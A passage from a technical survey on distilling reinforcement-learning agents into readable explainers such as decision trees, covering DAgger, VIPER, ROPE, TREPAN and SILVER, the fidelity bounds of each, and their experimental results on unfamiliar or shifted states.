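With the vectors reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Clustering had a similar effect. Someone who studied either simplified version would underestimate how well the original handles new structures.

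The third method produced the opposite error. Its simplified version matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On these deeper strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often, so someone who relied on the simplified version would overestimate the original. Underestimating a system could lead someone to reject one that works, but overestimating it is more dangerous when deciding whether to deploy it.

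The third method also shows that a model can pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another. A researcher who tested the simplification only on new structures would have concluded that it was reliable.

The lost detail seems to include fine distinctions between nesting depths. The researchers' analysis suggests that the simplified vectors mainly preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That may be enough for simpler, familiar strings, where few open brackets compete for attention. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, an eight-dimensional version performed poorly, although the original often succeeded.

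Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks, trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code, and simplified one head at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but the match was not discernibly worse on more deeply nested Java code. The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and standard keywords, which can often be guessed from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program. With one head simplified, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

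The researchers consider two explanations for these gaps. The data used to simplify the network may lack the relevant cases, and adding more deeply nested strings could then help. Or the important features may be present but weak, so any method that keeps only the strongest features discards them. Missing data can't explain the third method's error, since that method uses no data. Adding unfamiliar states to an explainer's training set therefore addresses coverage gaps, but the explainer may still be too simple to represent what the agent does in those states.

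All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The simplified networks are also much closer to the originals than a decision tree is to an agent. Their failure is therefore notable, but the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how badly a tree would do.

### What people learn from an agent's usual runs

People who watch recordings of an agent face the same problem as a fitting program. They see a sample of states and actions, form an idea of the agent's rule and apply it elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to improve that sample. Their method has four steps:

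1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random point.
2. Let a separate exploration policy act for a fixed number of steps, to reach a state the agent seldom visits.
3. Hand control back to the agent for the rest of the run.
4. Show people a video of what the agent does from there.

*Explore-Go* later used a similar handover to train agents, but here the agent is not changed. Every state the exploration policy finds is reachable because the policy uses only valid moves, whereas states drawn at random may not be.

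Ideally, the exploration policy would reach each state as often as runs in deployment will start from it. If the environment works the same way in training and deployment, matching the starting states is enough to match the runs, because the same agent acts from those states. The deployment distribution is usually unknown, so Frost and colleagues aim for an even spread over all reachable states. A user who expects deployment to resemble training could restrict the search to states near those seen in training.

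They consider five ways in which deployment might differ from training:

| Change in deployment | Expected benefit from the videos |
|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | Good, if exploration covers the new starting states |
| It starts somewhere it could not have reached | Unlikely |
| The map changes in a way that hardly affects the agent's internal representation | Good |
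| Actions have different effects everywhere | Unlikely |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Partial |

The partial case is like a robot meeting one slippery patch of floor. The videos can't show where the robot will slide, but they may show what it does after it slides somewhere unusual. For the third row, the videos can't establish whether a missing piece of wall will change the agent's actions. It may do so even if it looks trivial to a person, as small edits did in Amidar. Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of change.

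Their study used a grid of four connected rooms and participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant watched 10 videos and answered 10 questions. One group saw randomly chosen runs from the agent's usual starting room. A second group saw runs that started in the same room and included the states in which the agent was most certain of its action. The third group saw runs that began after a hand-written exploration policy had picked a reachable state at random and navigated to it.

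In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from a given state.

| Videos shown | Correct on first task | People | Correct on second task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Runs with the most certain decisions | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
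| Runs after exploration | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

Guessing would give 33% on the first task. The exploration group scored 36%, significantly better than the other two groups, but this doesn't show that its participants understood the agent. With only about 100 answers in the group, scoring three points above chance could easily be luck.

Participants who had seen only the agent's usual runs did far worse than people who had seen nothing and guessed. One of the wrong videos always showed a successful run, so they may have chosen it because success was all they had seen. If so, they had learned a rule from the usual runs that was accurate in the starting room but wrong in the test room. Each group had only 10 people, so the result needs replication.

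The second task showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. It used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms. If all four rooms appeared equally often, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any group.

Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the participants probably had little experience with reinforcement learning, and that the environment was simple enough that a perfect exploration policy could be written by hand. They suggest testing the method with developers who have time to learn how an agent behaves. They also noticed that many participants seemed to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Videos of successful runs from a single room give people no reason to drop that assumption.

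## Letting the explainer's own mistakes choose the next states

Frost and colleagues reached unusual states with an exploration policy that someone had to write. An explainer can also reach such states by accident. If it controls the run and picks an action the agent wouldn't, the run may enter a state the agent never visits, and a researcher can then query the agent there. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a learner (here, the explainer) copies an expert (the agent).

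### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and colleagues trained simple controllers to copy a planning program that plays near-perfect Super Mario Bros. The planner jumps over obstacles from some distance away, so its runs don't show how to escape when Mario is standing right against one. The controllers often got stuck there, and recording more of the planner's runs didn't help because those runs also lacked these states. In a racing game, the human expert's laps were so similar that adding more didn't reduce how often the controller trained on them fell off the track.

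Researchers call this kind of copying behaviour cloning, and its classical worst case is severe. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy $e$ disagrees with the agent $\pi$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the agent visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(e)\le J(\pi)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

On the agent's own states, the copy makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes per run on average, and each one can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $T=100$ and a 1% error rate, the copy averages one mistake per run, which can spoil all 100 steps. This happens if the copy always makes its one mistake on the first step and never recovers. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and every later step then goes wrong, it spoils 37 steps on average. In both cases, its fidelity on the agent's own states is 99%.

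### When recorded runs are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that this bound is often too pessimistic. Its analysis uses the chance $\rho$ that the copy and the agent choose differently at least once in a run. Until they first differ, they pass through the same states, so $\rho$ is the same whichever is in control. If a run can earn at most $R$, the copy loses at most $R\rho$.

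The improvement comes from how fast $\rho$ falls as researchers record more runs. Suppose the fitting program picks, from $|\Pi|$ candidates, the explainer that makes the recorded actions most probable. With $n$ runs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{reward lost}\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of a run matters here only through its effect on $R$. If each step can earn one point, doubling the length doubles the number of runs needed for the same loss, whereas under the older analysis it quadruples that number.

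The result assumes that the agent is deterministic, that the explainer applies the same rules at every step, and that the candidate explainers include an exact copy of the agent. Under those assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the agent during the explainer's own runs does not improve on this result in general. For agents that act at random, the number of runs needed can still grow with the square of the length of a run, however the researcher collects them.

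A small decision tree usually can't copy a neural network exactly, so it fails the last assumption. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with simulated walking robots. The experts saw the full state, but the learners saw only a few recent observations, so they couldn't always reproduce the expert's choice. The researchers varied the length of a run from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the rewards so that length alone would make no difference. Longer runs hurt cloning badly, but had much less effect on learners that queried the expert along the way. The paper suggests that errors may compound more fundamentally because the learner can't represent the expert than because it lacks data. Those learners were neural networks, and a tree with eight leaves is probably even less able to represent its expert.

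Two other conditions can make cloning worse than the classical bound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points to evidence that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with run length, and that a better learning procedure alone can't prevent this. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds exponential dependence on run length when the expert's feedback is noisy. Querying the expert during the learner's runs makes the dependence polynomial.

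### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), adds the missing states in rounds:

1. Run the agent, record its action in every state it visits, and fit a first explainer.
2. Run the current explainer and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the agent for its action in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier ones and fit a new explainer to the whole set.
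5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the explainer that does best in validation.

Suppose the three-line tree controls the robot on the slippery floor and, as in the earlier example, the robot slides from (4,3) to (4,4). The tree then takes it right to (5,4), where it pushes against the wall for the rest of the run. The trained policy's label for both cells is "down". With those two labels added, a fitting program might return this:

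```
if column ≤ 8 and row ≤ 3:    move right
if column ≤ 8 and row > 3:    move down
otherwise, if row ≤ 8:        move up
otherwise:                    move right
```

The new tree still matches the robot in all 16 states on its route. It agrees with the robot in at least 50 of the 103 cells other than the goal, up from 38 for the old tree. But the second line is too broad. In cell (7,4), for example, the robot and the old tree both go right, while the new tree outputs "down". Later rounds would correct this only if the tree's runs reached such cells.

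On a dry floor, DAgger would add no new states, because the three-line tree already follows the robot's route and running it produces the same 16 states. The tree would stay wrong in 65 of the 103 cells. DAgger gets new states only when the explainer makes a mistake or chance pushes it off the route.

The method's guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can cost. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest error rate that any candidate explainer achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds. If $N$ is roughly $uT$ or more, at least one of the explainers satisfies

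$$J(e)\le J(\pi)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the middle term is 1 if $u=1$ and 5 if $u=5$. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

Ross and colleagues also prove that, on the states the explainer itself visits, its rate of disagreement with the agent is at most $\varepsilon_N$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. If the tree is too small, $\varepsilon_N$ can still be large however many rounds the researcher runs. The proofs also require a type of fitting method that decision trees don't have, as Bastani and colleagues point out, so DAgger is a heuristic for trees.

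In the racing game, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger's learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the learner travelled 2,980 units on average, in stages about 4,250 units long. It averaged slightly more, 3,030, when the planner kept control part of the time in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues think this is because early learners get stuck and fill the dataset with states from one spot. They also warn that early learners may visit states that become irrelevant as the learner improves, which DAgger still keeps in the training set.

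### VIPER, and mistakes that cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani and colleagues' Q-DAgger multiplies each one by the weight described earlier, $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, which is largest where the worst action would cost the most. VIPER adapts this to decision trees. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the latest tree several times (the agent, in the first round) and label every state with the agent's action.
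2. Add these states to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new set with CART, a standard program that repeatedly picks the check that best separates the labels.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that does best in validation. The resampling in step 3 has the same effect, on average, as weighting the errors, so the researcher can use CART unchanged. The guarantee becomes $J(e)\le J(\pi)+T\varepsilon_N$ plus a term that grows at most logarithmically. The factor $u$ is missing because $\varepsilon_N$ already accounts for how serious each mistake is, through the weights. A tree can keep $\varepsilon_N$ small by choosing the right actions in the critical states.

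Bastani and colleagues use a small decision problem to show why counting errors can mislead. In one version of it, an agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor whose cells run from −99 to 99, and it has 300 steps. A passage down from cell −98 leads to a prize of 300 points. Cell 99, at the right-hand end, pays 299.5. The agent walks left to −98, goes down and earns 300. Only two trees are available:

| | Always left | Always right |
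|---|---|---|
| Cells the tree passes through | 0 to −99 | 0 to 99 |
| Wrong choices in those 100 cells | 1 | 99 |
| Reward | 0 | 299.5 |
| Matches on the agent's own 99-cell route | 98 | 0 |

The always-left tree makes a single mistake, but it misses the passage and gets no reward. The always-right tree differs from the agent in almost every choice, but these choices lose no reward by themselves, because the agent could still turn round and reach the larger prize. Only the final step into cell 99 loses half a point. Bastani and colleagues conclude that a learner should minimise the reward lost through its own choices, and by that measure the always-right tree does much better.

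VIPER's weights don't produce this result, because they are based on the worst action in each state rather than the action the tree takes. In this problem, an unavailable action ends the run, so trying to go down anywhere except cell −98 loses all 300 points. The weight is therefore 300 in every cell from −98 to 98, and the always-left tree still has the lower weighted error. VIPER would pick the better-scoring tree only if it produced both trees and compared their rewards in validation.

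*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness by penalizing a tree according to the specific action it chooses. Its method, Dpic, uses only states from the agent's own runs, and the penalty for action $a$ is $V(s)-Q(s,a)$. In the corridor, the always-right tree has zero penalty along the agent's entire route, so Dpic would choose a tree that never matches the agent there. The paper's second version adds a further penalty for each disagreement with the agent. In the corridor, a large enough disagreement penalty would make always-left the chosen tree again.

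The always-right tree is clearly the better replacement for the agent, but it is useless as an explanation because the agent never goes right. The always-left tree describes 98 of the agent's 99 choices but leaves out the one that earns the reward. An explanation of this agent needs a branch for cell −98, and a tree too small to contain one will be inadequate whichever score is used.

### Tree sizes and scores

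In larger tasks, weighting made the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, where the best possible score is 21, VIPER reached 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues attribute the gap to VIPER's focus on critical states. The table gives their results for four tasks.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Agent's score |
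|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Small trees are easier to read and much faster to check formally, but the half-cheetah tree is far too large to read in full. The scores also don't measure fidelity, since many policies can keep a pole upright.

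In a much broader comparison, Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 linear formulas, trees and small neural networks to existing agents. They scored each copy by its reward, on a scale from a random player's reward to the original agent's. When they compared cloning with DAgger, they gave both the same total number of labelled states, so DAgger's advantage didn't come from more data.

| Environments | Copies | Methods compared | Result |
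|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classic control tasks | 35,000 | Cloning, DAgger, Q-DAgger | DAgger beat cloning; copies almost always matched the agent |
| 4 simulated robots (MuJoCo) | 5,000 | Cloning, DAgger | DAgger did best; copies fell short of the agent on average |
| 4 Atari games, with objects listed as numbers | 400 | DAgger, Q-DAgger | Q-DAgger did best; copies fell short of the agent on average |

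This is good evidence that a copy that will take control should learn from its own runs. The case for weighting is weaker, since the Atari results come from only five repetitions per method and Q-DAgger needs agents that estimate action values. The averages also pool very different copies, including trees with only a few nodes. None of the copies solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers.

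When several agents interact, the researcher must also decide which agents the trees replace during the runs. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, compare two methods. IVIPER puts one tree in control of one agent while the original networks control the others. MAVIPER runs all the trees together and grows them jointly, using predictions of what the other trees will do. When a single tree up to six levels deep replaced its agent, both methods reached at least 75% of the original performance in most settings.

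Running the trees together helped most when agents had to coordinate. In one task, two defenders must cover two targets against an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for IVIPER's and 24% for trees fitted only to the original agents' runs. The adversary has no partner, and its trees did about equally well with all three methods. Milani and colleagues suspect the adversary's strategy is simple enough to learn from the original runs.

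### An explainer that never acts

An explainer's mistakes don't compound when it only describes the agent, because the agent still chooses every action and so determines the next state. If the explainer is wrong on 1% of the agent's states, it makes about one wrong prediction per 100 steps, and an early mistake doesn't lead to more later. Mistakes can compound if someone uses the explainer to forecast a whole run by feeding each predicted action into a simulator, because its predictions then determine the next states.

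Another problem is that DAgger's guarantee limits disagreement on the states that the explainer would reach, whereas a reader usually needs fidelity on the states that the deployed agent will meet. The two sets overlap if something in deployment pushes the agent off its route in the way that the explainer's mistakes did. On the slippery floor, for example, the robot itself may enter the labeled cells (4,4) and (5,4), but it will never enter them if the floor stays dry.

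The extra states can still separate rules that agree on the agent's usual route, but only if one of the rules leads the explainer somewhere new. In CoinRun's training levels, an explainer that follows "goes right" and one that follows "goes to the coin" would both run to the right-hand end, where the coin is, so DAgger would keep collecting levels in which both rules fit. It also can't produce states with a moved coin or doorway, because those states are unreachable.

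The drawback is that a small tree has to fit states the agent may never visit. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games. The agent played the first 10 games, and the trees played the other 790. Suppose a tree has room for one more branch, which could correct either 2% of the states from the agent's games or 5% of the states from the trees' games. If every game contributes the same number of states and all states have equal weight, the second option improves the overall score about 200 times as much, although it may add nothing to a description of the agent. The conflict is usually milder, because the trees' games come to resemble the agent's as the trees improve.

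Li, Yu and colleagues raise the same concern, noting that states the agent never encounters can still affect the tree's structure. They tested this on Pong with trees limited to a size of 80, measuring the distance between the states a tree visits when it plays and those the agent visits. The distance was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for Dpic, which played about as well. A version of VIPER that used only the agent's games stayed about as close to the agent as Dpic, but scored −7.6 instead of 21. Adding the trees' own states therefore seems to have improved VIPER's play but made its trees less like the agent. The measure compares which states the tree and the agent visit, not whether they choose the same action in the same state, so it is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

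*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite problem. It compares VIPER with a program that searches directly for the tree with the highest reward, limiting both to eight leaves. In a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible one. VIPER had used leaves on the right-hand side of the grid, which the agent often visits but the tree never reaches, so it had too few to avoid the holes on the left-hand side, where the tree does go.

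Vos and Verwer call those leaves wasted capacity, which is true if the tree will control the robot. But they are probably the most useful leaves in an explainer, because they describe places where the agent spends its time. The directly optimised tree doesn't imitate the agent at all, so its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

Extra states don't always require a bigger tree. In Engelhardt and colleagues' comparison of sampling methods, trees could be about half as deep when states came from the trees' own runs, although the comparison measured how well the trees controlled each task, not their fidelity.

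The multi-agent methods involve the same choice. If the networks will stay in control after deployment, IVIPER's runs are the better source of states, since all but one of the agents behave as they will in use. MAVIPER also discards training states in which too few of the trees would choose correctly. That makes sense for a team of trees that must succeed together, but it removes correct labels for states that the original networks may have handled easily.

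A researcher who wants the wider coverage can keep the two kinds of run separate, give the agent's own runs most of the weight, and report fidelity on each. Returning control to the agent, as Frost and colleagues did, also helps. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an older variant, AggreVaTe, in which the learner begins a run and the expert finishes it. In the slippery room, the tree's mistake would take the robot to (5,4), and the trained policy would take over from there, stepping down to row 3 and leaving through the doorway.

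## Adding shifted and borderline states to the training set

When an explainer acts in the environment, its mistakes can lead it to states that the agent avoids, but not to states where a doorway or coin is in a new place. To label those states, a researcher has to construct them and query the agent there. One approach changes recorded states in the ways that would cause the explainer to make the most errors. Another looks for states close to the point where the agent's action changes.

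### Trees that generate their own queries

This idea is older than most work on explaining agents. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. The networks were classifiers, not agents. Ordinary tree-fitting programs run short of data as a tree grows, because every check divides the remaining examples. One dataset had 303 heart patients, about 273 of them available for fitting in each test. After four checks that each split the data evenly, only about 17 patients are left to choose the next check. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that satisfy all the checks so far and queries the network for their labels, so it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each check.

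The program also picks which branch to extend next by choosing the one with the highest score. A branch's score is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree. For example, a branch that 5% of inputs reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.025, so the program extends it before a branch that 20% reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.02. Trees with at most 15 checks each matched their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples in four tasks.

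In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) applied a similar method to control policies as well as classifiers. They estimated the distribution of the recorded inputs as a mixture of bell curves, then drew new inputs directly from the part that reaches the current branch of the decision tree. An older method drew from the whole distribution and discarded whatever didn't reach the branch. If one input in 1,000 gets there, collecting 200 examples that way takes about 200,000 draws. On Mountain Car, their tree matched the policy in 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for a standard tree-fitting program. On a pendulum task with continuous actions, their tree's mean squared error was 0.56, compared with 1.66 for the standard program.

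They also prove that, with enough queries, their tree approaches the one the program would find with unlimited data from the estimated distribution. The method is therefore good at removing the noise of a small sample, but a state that is rare in the estimated distribution stays rare in the training set. TREPAN's score has the same weakness because it gives low priority to a branch that few inputs reach, even if the tree is always wrong there.

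TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it produces some unfamiliar inputs as a side effect. For the Four Rooms robot, that would mean taking the column from one of the 16 recorded states and the row from another. Of the 256 possible pairs, 186 are on the robot's route and 58 are in other cells where it could stand, including 20 in the upper-left room, which it never enters. The other 12 put the robot inside a wall.

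### Training against the worst shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues choose the unfamiliar inputs deliberately. Their method, ROPE (short for "robust post hoc explanations"), looks for the explainer with the smallest error under the worst of a set of shifts. Let $p$ be the distribution of recorded states and $\delta$ a list of changes, one for each feature. Moving every state from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives the shifted distribution $p_\delta(x)=p(x-\delta)$. For a model $\pi$, a family $\mathcal{E}$ of readable models and a measure of error $\ell$, the chosen explainer is

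$$\hat e=\arg\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\delta}\,\ell\bigl(e(x),\pi(x)\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes allowed.

Finding the worst shift exactly can be too slow, so ROPE minimises an upper bound instead:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\ell\bigl(e(x+\delta),\pi(x+\delta)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(e(x+\delta),\pi(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

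The left side applies one change to every state, while the right side uses the worst change for each state, so a researcher can perturb states one at a time without handling whole distributions. A low bound guarantees robustness to the allowed shifts, but the bound can be pessimistic, so a high one doesn't prove that the explainer is fragile. Suppose there are two equally common states and two allowed changes, one causing an error only in the first state and the other only in the second. Neither change produces an error rate above 50% when applied to both states, but the bound is 100%.

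The set $\Delta$ has to be limited, or no explainer would do well. Lakkaraju and colleagues want at most $s_0$ features to change, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$, because people usually ask what would happen if a few things were different. That set is awkward to search, so they replace it with

$$\sum_i|\delta_i|\le s_0,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\delta_{\max}.$$

With $s_0=2$ and $\delta_{\max}=1$, two features can each move by 1, or ten features can each move by 0.2. If the explainer's average worst-case error within these limits is at most $\varepsilon$, changing any one feature by up to $\delta_{\max}$ has nearly the same effect on the explainer's output and the model's. For numerical outputs, the two effects differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average.

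This objective can expose an explainer that uses the wrong one of two perfectly correlated features. If each feature can shift by up to 0.5, every state within 0.5 of the threshold has an allowed shift that makes the two rules disagree. The wrong rule's worst-case error is then about 38% on a standard normal sample, while the right rule makes no errors. With a limit of 0.1, the wrong rule's error would be about 8%.

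ROPE has two training procedures. The first suits explainers, such as linear models, whose weights a program can adjust gradually. For each recorded state, the program approximates the error as a straight-line function of the changes and finds the allowed change that raises the error most. It then adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce the error at the changed state. With $s_0=1$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.5$, it moves the two features with the steepest slopes by 0.5 each. The exact slopes also depend on how the output of the model being explained responds to each feature, which a researcher who can only query that model would have to estimate.

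The second procedure produces a set of if-then rules. It draws $k$ random changes from the allowed set and applies them to each recorded state. A rule counts as wrong on a state if its output differs from the model's on any of the $k$ changed copies. A search program then picks a limited number of rules, balancing these errors against the share of states the rules cover.

To keep the search manageable, this procedure checks whether a rule applies in the original state but not whether it applies in the changed copies. If the two features are always equal in the sample, a rule about one applies in the same recorded states as a rule about the other, so both get the same error and the procedure can't distinguish them. The procedure favours rules for regions where the model's output is stable, which isn't quite the same as identifying the features the model uses.

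### Tests on bail, school and health records

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset contained two groups, from different states, school districts or counties. The researchers fitted explainers of a neural network to data from one group and measured fidelity on both.

The table compares ROPE with three earlier methods. LIME and SHAP fit linear models around individual inputs, and here several of these models together describe the whole network. MUSE fits rules to the training data alone. ROPE appears both as a single model and as several models, one for each cluster of similar people. Each cell gives fidelity on the first group, then on the second.

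| Explainer | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
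| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 12% to 23% of its original value for the earlier methods, with MUSE losing the most, and by 0% to 7% for ROPE. LIME and SHAP lost less than MUSE, probably because they already perturb inputs at random when they fit their models, but they don't train against the worst-case change.

A small percentage drop can make a poor explainer look good. ROPE's single linear model lost no fidelity on the school data, but its fidelity was only 0.57 to begin with, and always giving the more common of two answers scores at least 0.50. On the second group, it did no better than SHAP in any of the three datasets. The versions with several models are more convincing, since they beat every earlier method on the second group and roughly matched or beat them on the first. The comparison includes no single linear model trained without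 the worst-case objective, so we can't tell how much that objective lowers fidelity.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested the content of the explanations by replacing the neural network with a readable rule set trained on the bail data, then fitting explainers using the shifted data. ROPE's single rule set shared 6.2 rules with the original, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. So ROPE seems to recover more of a model's actual rules, despite the shortcut in its rule-based procedure.

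These models were all classifiers, and a prediction about one defendant doesn't affect which defendant comes next, so the tests can't show how a small shift grows over an agent's run. Both groups were also real people, whereas changing an agent's state can produce one that can't occur. The results are good evidence that training on perturbed inputs helps under moderate, natural shifts, but only indirect evidence about agents.

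*ORCAID* adds random rather than worst-case noise to agents' states. It uses a standard deviation of 0.15 on features scaled from 0 to 1 and leaves yes-or-no features unchanged. The noise is kept small because it is meant to stop small errors from carrying the explainer away from familiar states, so it wouldn't prepare an explainer for a larger change, such as a rearranged building.

### Looking for borderline states

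States near a change of action can be far more informative than typical ones. Suppose a driving agent brakes when the car ahead is closer than some threshold between 0 and 64 metres. A researcher can query the agent at 32 metres, then in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six queries locate the threshold to within a metre, while querying at every metre would take more than 60. But this works only if the action changes once. If the agent also stops braking at distances below 2 metres, the search would probably miss that second change.

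Explainers can also be least accurate near these changes. In an artificial task with two features, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* fitted small explainers around 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The average squared difference between the explainer's probability and the network's was 0.109 close to those points and 0.054 over the wider neighbourhoods used for fitting.

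Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, built an explainer for agents from such states. Their method, SILVER, works as follows:

1. Run the agent 100 times and calculate the Shapley values of every visited state, one for each feature.
2. Sort these lists of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find points about equally far from the centres of two clusters, and look up the recorded states they came from.
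4. Fit a linear formula to those states. The explainer chooses one action on one side of the resulting boundary and the other action on the other side.

The tests used CartPole and a two-action version of Mountain Car, with three agents in each. In CartPole, all three explainers earned the maximum reward in 10 test runs. In Mountain Car, two earned more than their agents and one earned slightly less. These results support SILVER as a way to build a simple controller, but they are weak evidence of how closely its formulas describe the agents.

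SILVER infers the actions for boundary states from the clusters, without querying the agent. This may be adequate with two actions, but with more, a state can lie near several clusters at once. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) therefore query the agent for its action in each boundary state. They pick one boundary state for every pair of clusters, which gives 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man (nine actions) and 153 in RoadRunner (18 actions).

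Those are very small training sets to extract from 1,000 recorded games. The clusters also don't necessarily correspond to actions. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the formulas fitted to the 36 states cover only four of the nine actions, so the nine clusters can't each represent a different action the agent chose in those states. Higher fidelity also didn't always mean higher reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, one logistic regression matched its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a RoadRunner tree matched its agent in only 54.7% of states but outscored it.

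Qian and colleagues' ReShap fits the explainers to every visited state instead of selecting boundary states. It calculates Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The table shows each explainer's reward as a percentage of its agent's. DQN (the deep Q-network), PPO and A2C are methods of training an agent.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
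|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action's number as a quantity. In LunarLander, 0 means "do nothing", 1 means "fire the left engine" and 2 means "fire the main engine". A prediction halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine is therefore 1, which fires the left engine.

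The table omits the A2C agents in the two Atari games because each repeated a single action throughout its recorded runs. The Ms. Pac-Man agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the RoadRunner agent chose action 4 in all 278,159, so the fitted trees had one leaf each. Constructed states would be most useful for these agents, because a query in an altered maze could reveal whether the agent ever does anything else.

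None of the three methods makes such queries. SILVER and its extension choose their boundary states from the recorded ones, and ReShap uses all the recorded states, so every training state is one the agent visited. This avoids impossible states but leaves gaps in coverage. It is also unclear whether selecting borderline states helps, because the researchers compared ReShap directly with SILVER only on CartPole, where the two earned similar rewards. A sensible compromise would be to add borderline states to the full recorded sample, with a small weight, instead of replacing the sample with them.

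### Impossible states and arbitrary labels

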